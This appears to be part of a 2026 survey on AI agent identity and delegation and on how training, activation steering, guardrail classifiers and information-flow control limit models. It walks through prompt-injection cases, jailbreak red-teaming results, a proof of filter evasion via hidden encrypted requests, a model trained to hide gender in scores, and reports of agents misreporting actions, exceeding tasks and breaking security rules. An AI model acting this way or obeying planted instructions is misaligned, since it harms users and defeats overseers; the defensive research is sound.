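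PROSE also passed all 57 tests on altered copies of three models and raised no false alarms on the three original models without a fingerprint. Three models are far too few to support an accusation, since a test that wrongly flagged 63% of models without a fingerprint would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the three.

Resistance to deliberate removal is harder to assess. A thief might fine-tune, merge or prune a model anyway, and several older fingerprints did not survive even these general changes. Someone who knows which method the developer used could target that fingerprint directly, and a 100% score against general changes is weak evidence that it would survive.

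## How do people and AI agents prove who they are and what they may do?

People and AI agents prove who they are with a secret, such as a password or a private key. This is called authentication. Authorisation, the check on what they may do, relies on a token, which is a string that a service accepts as evidence of permission. A doctor who logs in with her own password passes authentication, but the hospital should still stop her from opening her neighbour's record.

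In 2026, checks of identity and permissions work well for a person using one service. They give less assurance about an AI agent, a program that uses a model to choose and carry out actions, because an agent with a valid token may be following somebody else's instructions.

### Keys, logins and stolen sessions

Hospital software that uses a model service typically sends an API key, a long random string, with every request. The service looks up the key to find the account and its limits. Anyone who copies the key can make requests that are billed to the hospital.

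A person usually logs in instead, and one of the strongest ways to do so is a passkey. The service sends a random challenge n, and the user's device returns

s = Sign(d; n, w),

where d is a private key and w is the address of the website that asked. The service checks s with the public key it stored when the user registered. A fake site can't reuse the signature on the real one, because it covers the fake site's own address.

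The weak point comes after the login, when the service gives the browser a session token so that the user doesn't have to sign every message. According to Gizmodo, a thief who copies this token before it expires takes over the session without the password or a second factor.

Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface* (2026) reports that hackers buy and resell ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini logins, often collected by malware. In one campaign observed by the security company CrowdStrike, criminals used a company's AI account to send nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, describes a software architect billed $25,000 for use he never authorised, and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million. A firm spending limit would have capped both bills.

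### One calendar and $200

Suppose the doctor asks an agent to book a train and a hotel for a conference, and allows it to read her work calendar and spend up to $200. Giving it her passwords would also let it read her email and spend whatever is in her bank account. OAuth, the usual standard for delegated access on the web, lets her grant narrower access. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data, builds on OAuth. The steps below follow MCP's *Authorization* (2026).

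The agent first asks the calendar server for data without a token. The server refuses, points the agent to an authorisation server, and names the scope the request needs, such as "calendar:read". The agent opens the authorisation server's login page in the doctor's browser. She logs in and approves the request there, so the agent never receives her password. Her browser then passes a one-time code back to the agent, which exchanges it for an access token.

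Someone might intercept the authorisation code on its way to the agent. To make a stolen code useless on its own, the agent picks a random number v at the start and sends the authorisation server only the hash, H(v). When the agent exchanges the code, it reveals v, and the server checks it against the hash.

Each MCP token works at only one server, so the agent needs two.

| | Calendar token | Payment token |
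|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The hospital's authorisation server | The bank's authorisation server |
| Acts for | The doctor | The doctor |
| Holder | The booking agent | The booking agent |
| Valid at | The calendar server | The payment server |
| Scope | Read the work calendar | Pay for travel, up to $200 in total |
| Expiry | 10 minutes, renewable for a day | 10 minutes, renewable for a day |
| Revocation | The doctor or the hospital tells the issuer to stop | The doctor or the bank tells the issuer to stop |

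Revoking a token doesn't always stop it from working immediately. If the calendar server checks only the signature and the expiry time, a token that the doctor cancels after two minutes still works for another eight. The server could check with the issuer on every request, but then the agent can't use the calendar whenever the issuer is offline.

The budget is harder to express than the calendar permission. OAuth scopes are short labels, but an extension called Rich Authorization Requests can include an amount. Even then, the token doesn't change when the agent spends money, so two payments of $150 would each appear to be within the limit. The payment server has to keep a running total and refuse the second.

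The "holder" row is the least secure. MCP uses bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. Tying a token to a private key that the agent must use with each request would stop a thief who copied only the token from using it.

### When the agent calls a second agent

The booking agent buys a train ticket for $70 and asks another company's agent to find a hotel. If it forwarded its payment token to that agent, the payment server's log would show only the booking agent. The Model Context Protocol forbids servers from accepting or passing on tokens issued for another server.

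The booking agent can instead exchange its token for a new one. *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed*, by the identity software vendor Oleria, describes the OAuth standard for this exchange, which records the chain of agents inside the token. The new token would show that the hotel agent is acting for the doctor and that the booking agent passed the task on. The doctor's original token can also list the agents allowed to act for her, so that the issuer refuses any others. Under the standard, a server deciding whether to allow a request considers only the current agent in the chain, and the earlier agents are recorded for the audit log.

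Permissions should shrink at each step. The hotel agent needs the dates of the trip but not the calendar, and it should be able to spend no more than the remaining $130. The issuer also has to reserve that $130, so that

money spent + limits passed on + first agent's remaining limit ≤ $200.

If the booking agent kept its own $130 as well, the total could reach $330.

Permission passed along a chain of agents is also hard to cancel. If the doctor withdraws the booking agent's permission, the hotel agent's token keeps working until it expires, unless the issuer has linked the two. Cancellation is harder still when the agents belong to companies with different issuers. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 white paper by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues for the OpenID Foundation, lists trust between organisations and repeated delegation among the challenges for agent identity.

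### Genuine tokens, hostile instructions

Suppose the booking agent reads a hotel's web page that contains hidden instructions for agents to book the most expensive room under $130 and paste the guest's calendar into the "special requests" box. If the agent obeys, every check still passes, because the tokens are genuine, the doctor allowed the agent to read the calendar, and the price is within the limit. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of somebody who has none. Stronger authentication can't prevent this, because the right agent is making the request.

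Narrow authorisation limits the damage to $200 and one calendar, but permissions can still be combined to cause harm. Reading a calendar and filling in a form are each harmless, but together they let a stranger copy the calendar, which may contain patients' names. Preventing this requires limits, enforced outside the model, on where data can go.

An agent can also collect permissions as it works. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that OAuth deployments often assume short interactions, but an agent's task may run for a long time and need new privileges. MCP therefore specifies that when a server reports a missing scope, the agent should request a new token with the old scopes plus the missing one. A hidden instruction can also trigger such a request. The doctor would still have to approve it, but this protects her only if she reads it. South and colleagues list "consent fatigue" as a challenge,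 and someone asked for approval thirty times a day will probably give it every time.

### How far the standards have got

MCP's authorisation rules are optional, so a server can follow the protocol without checking who is calling. The rules depend on OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft. Programs that run on the user's own computer skip the OAuth steps and take their credentials from that computer.

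The July 2026 revision improved how an issuer identifies the program making a request. Under an older method, dynamic registration, a program sent its details to the issuer and immediately received an identifier. The November 2025 edition of the Model Context Protocol (2025) still listed this as an ordinary option. The July revision keeps it only for older systems, and the preferred identifier is now a web address where the developer publishes the program's details. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, wrote in September that most published guides did not yet reflect the change. The new identifier points to whoever controls the website, but it can't show what a particular copy of the agent is doing.

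*MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) describes an addition from June that lets an employer's login system approve servers centrally. The doctor would see fewer approval requests, but a mistake by the hospital's IT department would affect every agent the hospital's staff use.

Standards bodies are at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible project for NIST, the US standards agency, on how organisations should identify and control agents that act with little supervision. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a November talk on NIST's next steps. In February, NIST also started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which includes research on agent authentication, according to the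 consultancy IDMWORKS.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, recommends building on OAuth and MCP. According to the trade publication The Paypers, the foundation's white paper found that current systems cannot track an agent that alternates between acting alone and acting for a user. The booking agent, for example, might compare prices overnight on its own and buy a ticket in the doctor's name in the morning. An audit log that mixes the two kinds of activity can't show who was responsible for each action. CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) also distinguishes agents that run without a user from agents that carry a user's identity and intent.

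The existing rules are good enough to use for one person, one agent and a few servers, but nobody has yet shown that they are good enough for chains of agents across several companies.

### Verified identity and dangerous capabilities

Authorisation can also determine what a model will help with. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first of the company's models at that level. OpenAI says Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company planned to open advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, and later to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government, but OpenAI declined to name the companies involved.

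By late November, OpenAI's help pages described these levels of access:

| Access level | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | No access |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | No access |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

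Daybreak Blue had therefore not yet widened access to Astra much. Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, so an independent researcher has no ordinary way to get Astra.

An individual applying for OpenAI's trusted cyber access must be an adult with a paid plan. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes how the verification company Persona checks the applicant's government ID and signals such as the health of their device. The applicant also needs a physical security key, which stores a passkey and never releases its private key. According to an article on the FIDO Alliance's site, this makes compromised accounts harder to create and resell.

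The key protects the login against stolen passwords, but malware on a verified researcher's computer could still copy the session token. As an extra safeguard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses, so a thief elsewhere couldn't use a stolen API key.

An attacker could also avoid verification altogether. Approval for Astra mainly reduces how often it refuses, so verifying approved users achieves little if someone with an ordinary account can get similar help by prompting around the refusals. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its cyber rules, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitoring should catch some of the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

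Verifying people's identities makes it possible to hold them responsible for misuse, though a verified person may still have bad intentions. For example, OpenAI's contract makes customers liable for certain third-party costs if anyone misuses their approved credentials, and lifts the usual limits on that liability.

These checks also shut out legitimate defenders. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification. OpenAI admits that its own technical error removed some individuals' access, and reapplying does not guarantee getting it back. One user reports in the forum post *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* that they lost approved access this way and then failed the new check. The report is unverified but consistent with the policy. A person who loses every security key and recovery key may permanently lose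 their account.

The scheme also poses a privacy risk because approval doesn't include Zero Data Retention by default. OpenAI may therefore keep a researcher's prompts, which could describe a client's unfixed security flaws, alongside the researcher's verified name.

### Proving a fact without handing over the documents

*πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) proposes credentials that state a fact drawn from private documents without revealing the documents, so a service could ask for less information.

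The applicant checks the attestation report of a trusted execution environment (TEE), then sends the TEE encrypted access to accounts such as her bank and email. A program inside the TEE fetches documents from an approved list of sources, and a language model answers a fixed question about them. The TEE signs a credential containing the question, the answer, the sources and the applicant's public key. The answer might be, for example, that she has stable employment, with regular deposits from one payer over 14 months. The recipient checks the signature and the attestation without seeing a bank statement.

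The design depends on the trusted execution environment (TEE) being sound, and it doesn't cover physical attacks. A credential from a compromised machine stays valid after the compromise ends. The prototype ran on Google's cloud, which signs the attestation, so its users also have to trust Google.

Real documents can also mislead. Allen and colleagues point out that an oracle, the part that fetches the data, can show where the data came from but not that it is correct. Breckenridge and colleagues tested this with a credential that rates someone's knowledge of electronics out of 10 from 20 Amazon purchases, worth $550 on average. The score normally differed by an average of 0.45 points from the nearest of three frontier models' ratings. Adding $20 of carefully chosen purchases increased the gap to 1.24 points, and $100 increased it to 1.75. A lender that relied on such a score would give applicants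 a reason to buy things just to change it.

The recipient might also cheat by supplying a model trained to hide private facts in its answers. In another test, the researchers trained a model to end its score, now out of 100, in 0 for women and 5 for men. The scores used for training stayed within 5 points of the originals. The last digit revealed a person's gender only 55 to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A written answer, such as the sentence of evidence in the employment credential, has far more room for a hidden signal.

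For cyber access, a credential like this could confirm that an applicant has worked in security for five years without revealing who employed them. OpenAI would still need to recognise people it had banned. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest combining πCreds with older systems that can revoke a credential or stop one person from collecting several identities.

The same method could describe an agent. A model in a TEE reads the agent's secret source code and signs its findings together with a hash of the code. The hospital can check that the running agent's attestation report contains the same hash. In a small trial on a toy web server, the audit found an exposed API key and a database vulnerability without revealing the code to the server's users. The researchers have not yet tested whether a dishonest developer could write code that misleads the auditing model.

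## How reliably can training and filters control a model's behaviour?

Training and filters can make bad behaviour rare, but they can't rule it out. In the best studies from 2025 and 2026, developers cut failure rates several-fold, but persistent testers still got through. This matters for the doctor's booking agent because its access tokens still work when it follows instructions on a stranger's web page.

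Developers use four main techniques.

| Technique | What it changes | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training on preferred answers | The weights, so that some kinds of answer become more likely | Paid once, during training |
| Training to rank instructions | The weights, so that the more trusted of two conflicting instructions wins | Paid once, during training |
| Activation steering | The numbers the model calculates on the way to an answer | A little on every request |
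| Guardrail classifiers | Which inputs and outputs get through; the model stays the same | Some on every request |

### Training on preferred answers

In this technique, the developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. A common method, direct preference optimisation, compares the model with a copy saved before this training began. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and π₀(y) the probability that the copy gives it. Training adjusts the weights to increase

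σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]),

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), and β a constant that controls how far the model drifts from the copy. The expression starts at 0.5. If β is 0.1 and the model becomes ten times as likely to give the preferred answer and a tenth as likely to give the rejected one, it rises to 0.61.

In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) used 9,544 examples to teach two open models, with 9 and 12 billion weights, which of two instructions to obey. In each example, a trusted message and a less trusted one each asked for a change to the other's text. A short program determined the right and wrong answers, so nobody had to judge them.

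They then divided each model's score on a task with a conflicting instruction by its score without one. A model that normally scores 80% but falls to 60% under a conflict would get 75%. On four benchmarks with more realistic tasks, training raised this measure by 34.3 points for the smaller model and 19.4 for the larger. In one case, a file in a software project contained an instruction to run an installer. The original model tried to run it, while the trained one summarised the project and asked first.

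Average scores on tasks without a conflict rose by 1.7 points for one model and fell by 1.1 for the other. In a few cases the models did better with a conflict than without one, which Chen and colleagues treat as a sign of over-defence. They did not report a rate of false refusals or test attackers who adapt to the trained model.

### Training to rank instructions by their source

OpenAI's models are meant to rank instructions in the order system, developer, user, tool. System messages come from the company that provides the model, developer messages from whoever built the application, and tool messages from documents, web pages and other programs. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the rule with sets. B₀ contains every possible answer, and Cᵢ contains the answers that satisfy source i. Working down the ranking,

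Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that leaves any answers, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the hospital's application forbids the model from recommending clinics, the doctor asks for a 100-word summary of a referral letter, and the letter contains a hidden instruction to recommend a clinic. The doctor's request is compatible with the hospital's ban, so the model follows both and ignores the hidden instruction. If the hospital had not mentioned clinics, a model that followed every instruction compatible with higher-priority ones would also follow the hidden instruction, since a 100-word summary can recommend a clinic. The hospital should therefore also tell the model to treat letters only as material to summarise.

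Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, which strengthens answers that earn a reward. Throughout training, a second model searched for messages that would make the current version fail. The tasks were simple enough for a program to check, such as never revealing a PIN. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe answers fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.

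A model can score well on such tasks by refusing any request containing the word "password", so the training also included harmless requests that looked forbidden. Without them, robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but the share of harmless requests handled correctly fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. But in ordinary chat, the full training lowered the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 71% to 66% and a user preference score from 0.46 to 0.40.

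Ranking instructions by priority can also fail in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. According to Chen and colleagues, some of the agents had mistaken messages from other agents for permission to override the security rules in their system messages. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can internally give too much weight to a user's request when a higher-priority instruction should overrule it.

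### Adding a direction to the activations

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Steering changes them directly:

h' = h + αv,

where h is the original list, v a direction associated with some behaviour, and α the strength. To find a direction for refusal, researchers subtract the average activations for prompts the model answers from the average for prompts it refuses. With just two numbers, if h = (1, 2), v = (0, 3) and α = 1, the result is (1, 5).

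Adding the fixed direction v affects every prompt, including safe ones. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AlphaSteer* on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, using seven families of attack built on 100 harmful questions. Adding the direction raised the share of attacks blocked from 48% to 100%, but in a test for excessive caution it cut the share of safe questions the model answered from 92.4% to 4.0%.

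Their own method replaces v with Δh, where Δ is a matrix chosen so that Δh is close to zero for ordinary prompts and close to v for malicious ones. Suppose ordinary prompts have activations like (4, 0), with a second number near zero, and a malicious prompt has activations (1, 2). A matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1.5) turns (4, 0) into (0, 0), which leaves the model unchanged, and turns (1, 2) into (0, 3), the full push towards refusal. With this method, the model blocked 91.9% of attacks and answered 91.2% of the safe questions, but it blocked only 63% of the hardest family of attacks. With about 4,000 activations per word-piece, each steered layer adds about 16 million multiplications, or 0.2% of the model's usual 8 billion.

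The method depends on the model representing malicious prompts differently from ordinary ones. A rival method, which steers the model only when a prompt appears malicious enough, misclassified mathematics problems as attacks, and all three models tested with it scored 0% on two mathematics tests. Sheng and colleagues have not shown that their own method works on larger models or on models trained to reason at length.

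Broader comparisons are less favourable to steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 steering methods, though not this one, on two small Gemma models. Any method that had a stronger effect than a written instruction in the prompt also did more overall damage to the model's other abilities. Steering can also make a model less safe. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), steering a Llama model towards compliance cut its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 86% to 30%.

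Side effects are also hard to predict from the steering directions. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models and found that similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the effect one had on another. Refusal may be several behaviours rather than one. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that one direction is enough to control refusals on safety grounds, but even five together don't reliably capture refusal in general.

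### Guardrail classifiers

A guardrail classifier is a filter that checks the prompt, the answer or both, and blocks content it classifies as harmful. Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one filter for prompts and another for answers. The company trained both on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

Some answers look harmless until someone reads them together with the question. The newer system of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore judges the whole exchange. It begins with a probe, a weighted sum of the protected model's own activations, which is very cheap because the model has already calculated them. In one example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per word-piece, while a small separate language model needs 8 billion. The probe passed about 5.5% of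 traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combined their scores as

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

Testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours to get a protected model to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found one serious failure, defined as an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No attack worked on all eight. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the protection system flagged 0.05% of requests. Some of these were presumably real attempts at misuse, so the rate of false refusals should be lower. The system used 3.5% of the computing time of the older two-filter design.

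These are the best results of the four techniques, but they cover only a narrow set of topics. The filter would not detect a missing allergy in the hospital's summary, and it can't screen an encrypted prompt. Cunningham and colleagues also report that no paid tester found an attack on an earlier version of the system that worked for all eight questions, but experts outside the bounty programme later broke that version with automated tools.

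### What a clean test establishes

If a model passes 10,000 independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule given earlier. A service that handles a million similar requests could therefore still have about 300 failures.

A single failure in n independent trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, or 24 in a million for Anthropic's 198,000 attempts. But those attempts were not independent, because testers learn from each refusal and try again.

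Small counts also make it hard to compare systems. The older two-filter design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts, almost four times the rate of the newer system, which had one. If both systems were equally vulnerable, the newer one would still have had at most one of the 14 failures about 15% of the time by chance. The newer design is probably better, since it also went longer before its first serious failure, but the failure counts alone are weak evidence.

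The bound doesn't cover an attacker who searches for weak spots. Guo and colleagues hired 127 people to attack their trained model and offered a bounty for each type of task, usually $510, split among those who succeeded. About 0.4% of attempts worked. Because testers made an average of 52 attempts per task, they succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, compared with 36.2% for the original model. Having a second copy of the model check the answers reduced the 11.7% to 7.1%.

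The researchers also trained another model to attack the finished one. The attacking model rarely succeeded at first but improved as it learned, though more slowly when the answers were checked. This setup favours the attacker because a real developer can retrain the model or update a filter after noticing an attack. Until the developer does so, an attack may take only seconds to repeat, even if it took 30 hours to find, as the one against Anthropic's system did.

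### Some filters must fail

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. One co-author, Shafi Goldwasser, also worked on the earlier theorem about undetectable backdoors.

In their proof, a user hides an encrypted request in the random choices used to generate a prompt. The encrypted request looks random, so the prompt looks ordinary. A specially built model recovers the request from the prompt's wording, decrypts it and carries it out.

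The main theorem uses a time-lock puzzle to keep the filter from decrypting the attacker's message too. The puzzle is quick to set but slow to solve. The solver has to square a number many times, each time keeping only the remainder on division by n, the product of two secret primes. With n = 33, squaring 2 ten times gives 16. Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can get the answer faster by dividing 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then calculating 2⁴ = 16. With large primes, the attacker can set the puzzle quickly and the model has time to solve it, but a filter that runs for much less time can't.

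| What the filter checks | Filters covered | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Prompts, when the attacker and the model share a secret key | Any that run in polynomial time | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| Prompts, when the model has a public key | Any that run in polynomial time | Public-key encryption exists |
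| Answers | Any that run in polynomial time, even if slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |

The result about filtering answers applies when the harm is hard to recognise. In the proof, whether an answer is harmful depends on the solution to a puzzle hidden inside it. Recognising that a summary recommends a clinic doesn't require solving a puzzle, so the theorem doesn't rule out a filter for such recommendations.

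The theorems show that such models exist, not that any chatbot in use is one. Ball and colleagues concede that their model's behaviour may be "contrived", but argue that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, as in a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter will catch everything, though it doesn't show how often real filters fail.

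The theorems on prompts also assume a very large number of possible innocent prompts, so they wouldn't apply to a hospital that let doctors choose only from 200 fixed questions. They don't cover filters that read the model's internals either, such as Anthropic's probe, though this doesn't prove the probe secure. The theorems support the conclusion that an outside filter cannot guarantee the safety of every untrusted model. This is narrower than Ball and colleagues' conclusion that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment.

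### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model's behaviour had not met the company's standard. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in either respect.

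The tests caught the problem before public release, which counts in their favour. It is harder to tell how serious the problem was. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the original news report did not say which evaluations they were.

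Other behaviour had improved. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* mentions progress on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. The two changes may be connected, because a more persistent agent has more chances to look for a way around a limit, but the news reports give no evidence that one caused the other.

Inaccurate reporting is a particular problem in a hospital, because a doctor who reviews only an AI agent's own account of its drug orders will miss any order the agent misstates. To catch the error, she would have to compare the account with the pharmacy's records.

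## Which limits can be enforced outside the model?

Hospital software can block a wrong drug order even if the AI agent that wrote the order describes it falsely. The agent can only write a request, which ordinary software checks before any drug is dispensed. If the software rejects every dose above 50 milligrams that no doctor has approved, it only has to compare numbers and look up an approval, so no wording in a referral letter can change the result.

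In the 2024 talk *Security for Large Language Models*, Wagner asked whether engineers could build secure systems around a model that is vulnerable to prompt injection. They can for some kinds of harm, if they choose the right rules and the software that enforces them has no exploitable flaws.

### Permissions, isolation and approval

The oldest rule is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. A hospital assistant that summarises referral letters, for example, shouldn't have access to the pharmacy. Delegated tokens with narrow scopes are one way to enforce this. The limit holds however clever the injection is, but it can't prevent misuse of the permissions the task does require, so an assistant whose job is to send email can still send the wrong email.

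Isolation limits what a program can reach. The hospital might run the agent's code in a sandbox, usually a separate virtual machine, that connects only to the few systems the task needs. Each connection is a possible way out of the sandbox.

The software can also hold certain actions until a person approves them. The approval screen should show the drug, dose and patient from the request the software will carry out, not the model's description of it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) warns that approval prompts cause consent fatigue and give attackers a person to deceive, so a hospital should save these prompts for a few serious actions.

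### Restricting the form of an answer

Software can force a model's output into a fixed form through constrained decoding. Before the model picks each word or part of a word, the software gives zero probability to every choice that would break a formal grammar. If the grammar allows only "yes" and "no", the model can't write anything else, whatever its input contains.

A narrow grammar leaves little room for an attacker's message. A choice among n answers carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among eight departments carries at most three. Free text has room for a complete set of hidden instructions. Even with a narrow grammar, an attacker can combine many answers to send a longer message, since 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities.

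The grammar also can't ensure that an answer is right. A malicious email might still change the model's answer from "no" to "yes", and a field that accepts doses from 1 to 50 milligrams will accept 50 when the patient needs 5.

### An email that asks for a contract

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before each action. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES on this principle. One label marks whether the data is trusted, and another lists who may read it. Text made from several sources is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read it. If Ana, Ben and a supplier may read a contract, and Ana and Chloe may read an email, only Ana may read a text based on both.

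Suppose Ana, who buys equipment for the hospital, asks her assistant to summarise her three newest emails and send the summary to Ben. One email, from a stranger, contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to forward the supplier's contract to an outside address.

FIDES treats Ana's request as trusted and the text of the emails as untrusted. It stores the emails in variables and gives the planning model, which chooses the actions, only the variables' names. The planning model calls a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the contents. The software stores the summary in another untrusted variable, and the planning model passes it a command to send that variable to Ben. The rule for sending messages requires a trusted request and a trusted recipient but allows untrusted text in the message, so the software sends the summary. Only the second model processes the hidden instruction,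 and it cannot forward a contract.

The planning model can also choose to open an email itself. From then on, FIDES labels everything the model writes as untrusted, because the email may have influenced any of it. If the model then follows the stranger's instructions and tries to forward the contract, it breaks two rules.

| Rule | What the software requires | Why it refuses to forward the contract |
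|---|---|---|
| Consequential actions | A trusted request and a trusted recipient | The model wrote the request after reading an untrusted email |
| Confidentiality | Every recipient is a permitted reader | Only Ana, Ben and the supplier may read the contract |

Either rule would be enough, but both also block harmless actions. Once the planning model has opened the stranger's email, the first rule stops it from sending Ben his summary. If the hospital applied the second rule to the summary as well, Ben would receive it only if he were allowed to read all three emails.

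CaMeL, which Debenedetti and co-workers introduced in 2025, fixes its plan before it reads any emails. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The planning model receives Ana's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short Python program that reads the emails, has the second model summarise them and sends the result to Ben. A special interpreter then runs the program. The program contains no instruction to forward a contract, and an email cannot add one because the program is already written.

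A fixed program doesn't protect the values it handles. Suppose Ana had asked the assistant to send the contract to the address in the supplier's latest email. A forged email could supply the stranger's address, and the program would run as written. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and a policy uses the tags to allow or deny each tool call. The stranger is not a permitted reader of the contract, so the policy would deny the call to send it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives altered recipients and file names as examples of what these checks stop.

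### What the guarantee covers

Certain flows of data cannot occur, provided that the policy and the code that enforces it are right. Costa and colleagues make this precise with a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the hospital's data that differ only in their secret parts, and let g be the combined effect of the actions in one run. The property requires that

if d₁ and d₂ look the same to an outsider, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) do too.

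If two cases differ only in the contract price, for example two million or three, the same series of actions must leave the same public traces in both. The price therefore can't end up in an outgoing message.

An assistant's choice of actions can still reveal secret information. If it books an oncologist only after a positive test, anyone who sees the booking can infer the result. Costa and colleagues considered preventing this too, but that would have meant forbidding almost every publicly visible action after the assistant had read something secret.

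The guarantee also does not make the answer true. The stranger could use the email to tell the second model to write an empty summary, and FIDES would deliver that useless summary to Ben with the data correctly labeled.

Harm can also occur within the permissions granted. If Ana names the wrong Ben, or the model misunderstands her, the request is still trusted. In one of the researchers' banking tests, the assistant had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' descriptions, so the model judged by the amount alone and changed the password without breaking any rule.

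Finally, the code that enforces a limit may contain mistakes. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect influences. For example, a program might set "recall" to "no" and change it to "yes" if an email mentions a faulty scanner. If no email does, "recall" can keep its trusted label even though its value depends on what the emails said. Their extension of CaMeL has the same flaw.

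### What the protection costs

Researchers often use AgentDojo to measure how much such limits reduce the number of tasks an assistant can complete. The benchmark has 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with prompt injections planted in the data. When Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o, the unprotected assistant completed 84% of the tasks, averaged over the four areas. FIDES with its rules on completed 50%, and a simple assistant under similar rules completed 42%. The number of successful injections fell from 152 to zero.

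That zero is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers labelled as untrusted every type of field that the benchmark's injections use. A hospital would have to choose its labels without knowing where an attack will come from. The paper's introduction puts the loss from hiding data, before any rule blocks anything, at 6.3%, but the results tables show about 24 percentage points.

Some of the tasks the assistant could no longer complete are ones the rules should block. Many banking tasks require the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how a prompt injection works. Other tasks failed because the model mishandled variables, and a better model made fewer of these mistakes. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

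Peters-Gill and colleagues later tested CaMeL on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several specialised agents. In the table, multi-CaMeL is their extension for agents that call other agents.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Attacks that worked without CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% |
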